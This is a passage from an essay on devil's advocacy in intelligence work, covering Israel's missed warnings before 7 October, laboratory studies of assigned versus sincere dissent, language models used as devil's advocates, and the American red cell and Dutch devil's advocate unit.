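Past false alarms also made scepticism reasonable. Hamas reportedly planned to attack around Passover in spring 2023 but cancelled when it noticed changes in Israel's deployment, so the army recorded the warning as a false alarm. If that account is right, a warning that worked made later warnings less credible. Airports avoid this problem with projected threats because the software keeps a record of the threats it inserts.

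*Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes Aman's efforts since then to bring intelligence officers closer to the field and overcome the arrogance that contributed to the failure. But in August 2026, the October Council, which represents families of victims, reported that soldiers and officials still feared raising warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). The council is campaigning for an independent inquiry, and it collected testimony rather than surveying a representative sample. Still, a single devil's advocate can do little if everyone else thinks disagreement is risky.

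### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Laboratory studies give some support to devil's advocates. Schwenk's meta-analysis *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) combined experiments and found that participants did better when they received a critique of an expert's recommendation along with the recommendation itself. Dialectical inquiry, which presents a complete counterplan based on opposite assumptions, showed no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation alone. A critic may therefore only need to show what is wrong with a plan, without having a better one.

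*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of them. One likely reason is that people can treat a role-player's argument as an exercise, whereas a colleague who risks unpopularity by sincerely disagreeing gives them reason to wonder what they have missed.

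Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, tested whether dissent reduces groups' tendency to choose reading material that supports the option they already favour. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one had preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate procedure. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than the procedure did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

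These results are compatible, since a formal critique can be better than none and still be weaker than sincere disagreement. But participants worked on a task once, with no national stakes and no history with the critic, so the studies cannot show whether a devil's advocate keeps any influence after years of objecting to the same colleagues. The studies also measured ideas and choice of reading, which only indirectly indicate whether a group would detect a real threat.

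The Israeli officer does not fit neatly into either category, because his job was to dissent, but he pressed the same point four times in a week and seems to have believed it. His readers may have been unable to tell whether he believed his argument or was only doing his job. An organisation could reduce this problem by having the devil's advocate state separately how likely they think the dissenting view is. Readers should respond differently to "I am testing your reasoning and put this at 5%" than to "I believe this and put it at 50%".

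### Language models as dissenters

A language model can produce a counterargument for every decision at almost no cost, without the career risk a human dissenter might face. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested such devil's advocates in groups that received recommendations from another AI. Some argued against the AI's recommendation, and others against the group's majority view. They found some evidence that challenging the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately, usually without adding much to people's perceived workload.

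This study resembles the supervision of machines more than the Israeli case does, because its dissenter could challenge a machine's proposal. But the evidence is only suggestive, and the groups met the dissenter in a short experiment rather than hundreds of times at work.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 groups with unequal power, each made up of three senior members and one junior. The groups made decisions with and without counterarguments from a language model. Participants were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the model took part, and the junior members benefited most. Greater satisfaction is valuable if people are afraid to speak, but it does not show that the groups made fewer mistakes.

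Dissent that takes little effort to produce could also become easy to ignore. If a model objects to every command a coding agent proposes, its objections are as uninformative as those of a department that opposes every assessment, and the user has twice as much to read. A model that objects selectively could avoid this, but it would then be a second detector, and developers would have to measure its hit rate and false alarm rate. It should also not share the first system's blind spots, for the same reason that two human reviewers should judge independently.

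### The American attempt and the Dutch unit

The 1973 war also surprised US intelligence. That October, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, called for "an automatic challenge" to consensus in the analytical process. His staff spent about a year on the idea and interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some thought the role would push whoever held it towards ever more extreme positions, because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissenting view that the agency did not believe.

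The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect. By February 1975, the proposal had become a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important or controversial, or where a mistake would do great harm. This officer would follow the paper from start to finish and report in writing to the leadership when an error could be very damaging. No known record shows that Colby acted on the proposal.

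The US created a lasting unit only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, the director of central intelligence ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally. Its papers were meant to provoke thought, not to give authoritative assessments. This makes the unit easier for other analysts to tolerate, but also for decision-makers to disregard.

The Dutch military intelligence service established a devil's advocate in 2008, without first suffering a comparable surprise. Alexander Claver, who currently holds the post, described it in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. The small team reports directly to the service's director and has full access to information. In its early years it reviewed dozens of intelligence products a year and discussed its findings with the analysts. When it later began to assess how the organisation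 worked, some departments saw its reviews as a management tool rather than criticism from a colleague.

The Dutch team has begun to examine data, models and algorithms, its newest task and the most relevant to human-supervised defensive systems. Reading the finished report is no longer enough, because software now filters the data before analysts see them. INSS reports a similar concern about Israel's department, which is tiny compared with the volume of intelligence and has fallen behind in technical skill. A security operations centre could borrow the Dutch approach by having someone challenge its filters and exclusions rather than each alert.

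Claver regards the Dutch unit as a success, but most of the evidence comes from inside it. He also co-wrote the main academic account, *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)* (Claver and van de Meeberg, 2021), which presents the unit as a source of valuable feedback for managers. His article gives no figures on how often the unit's reviews changed an assessment or made it more accurate. It cites research favouring authentic dissent, which supports the unit's practice of investigating before it objects but does not show that its objections work.

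### What might make dissent count

Pascovich (2018), in *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, describes the purpose of a devil's advocate as encouraging doubt among both analysts and decision-makers. Doubt alone does not oblige anyone to act. Several additions might give it more effect:

| Feature | How it might help | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required written reply | The recipient must state the evidence for the official view | A stock answer may be enough |
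| Power to delay a decision | Leaders must deal with the objection first | In an attack, delay may be the greatest danger |
| Power to order more collection | The dissenter can look for evidence that would settle the question | It takes resources from other threats |
| Selection by cost of error | Objections are fewer and concern what matters most | Leaders may misjudge which errors would be costly |
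| Stated probability | Readers can distinguish belief from role-play, and managers can later check the forecasts | Rare events take many years to test |

The studies of assigned and sincere dissent tested none of these features. The 1975 American proposal included selecting cases by how much harm an error would do, but no organisation appears to have tried it in that form and measured the result.

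The power to order more intelligence collection looks particularly promising for warnings like those of September 2023. The devil's advocate had an argument about motive but needed evidence of preparations. Extra surveillance of Gaza would have taken far fewer resources than weeks of full alert. Southern Command planned more aerial surveillance in response to the signs on the night before the attack, but only for the following day.

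The power to delay a decision is useful when the decision is to act, such as launching a missile or running a destructive command. It would have been useless on 7 October, when the mistake was to do nothing. To guard against that kind of mistake, a dissenter would need the power to start a limited precaution, and would have to use it sparingly.

The written reply would be the easiest to test. An intelligence service could choose half of its devil's advocate memos at random and require the recipients to reply in writing within a week, naming the evidence that would change the official view. It could then compare the two halves to see how often analysts revised their assessments and whether their forecasts became more accurate. Surprise attacks are too rare to measure the effect, but the service could use the hundreds of smaller forecasts analysts make that can be checked within months.
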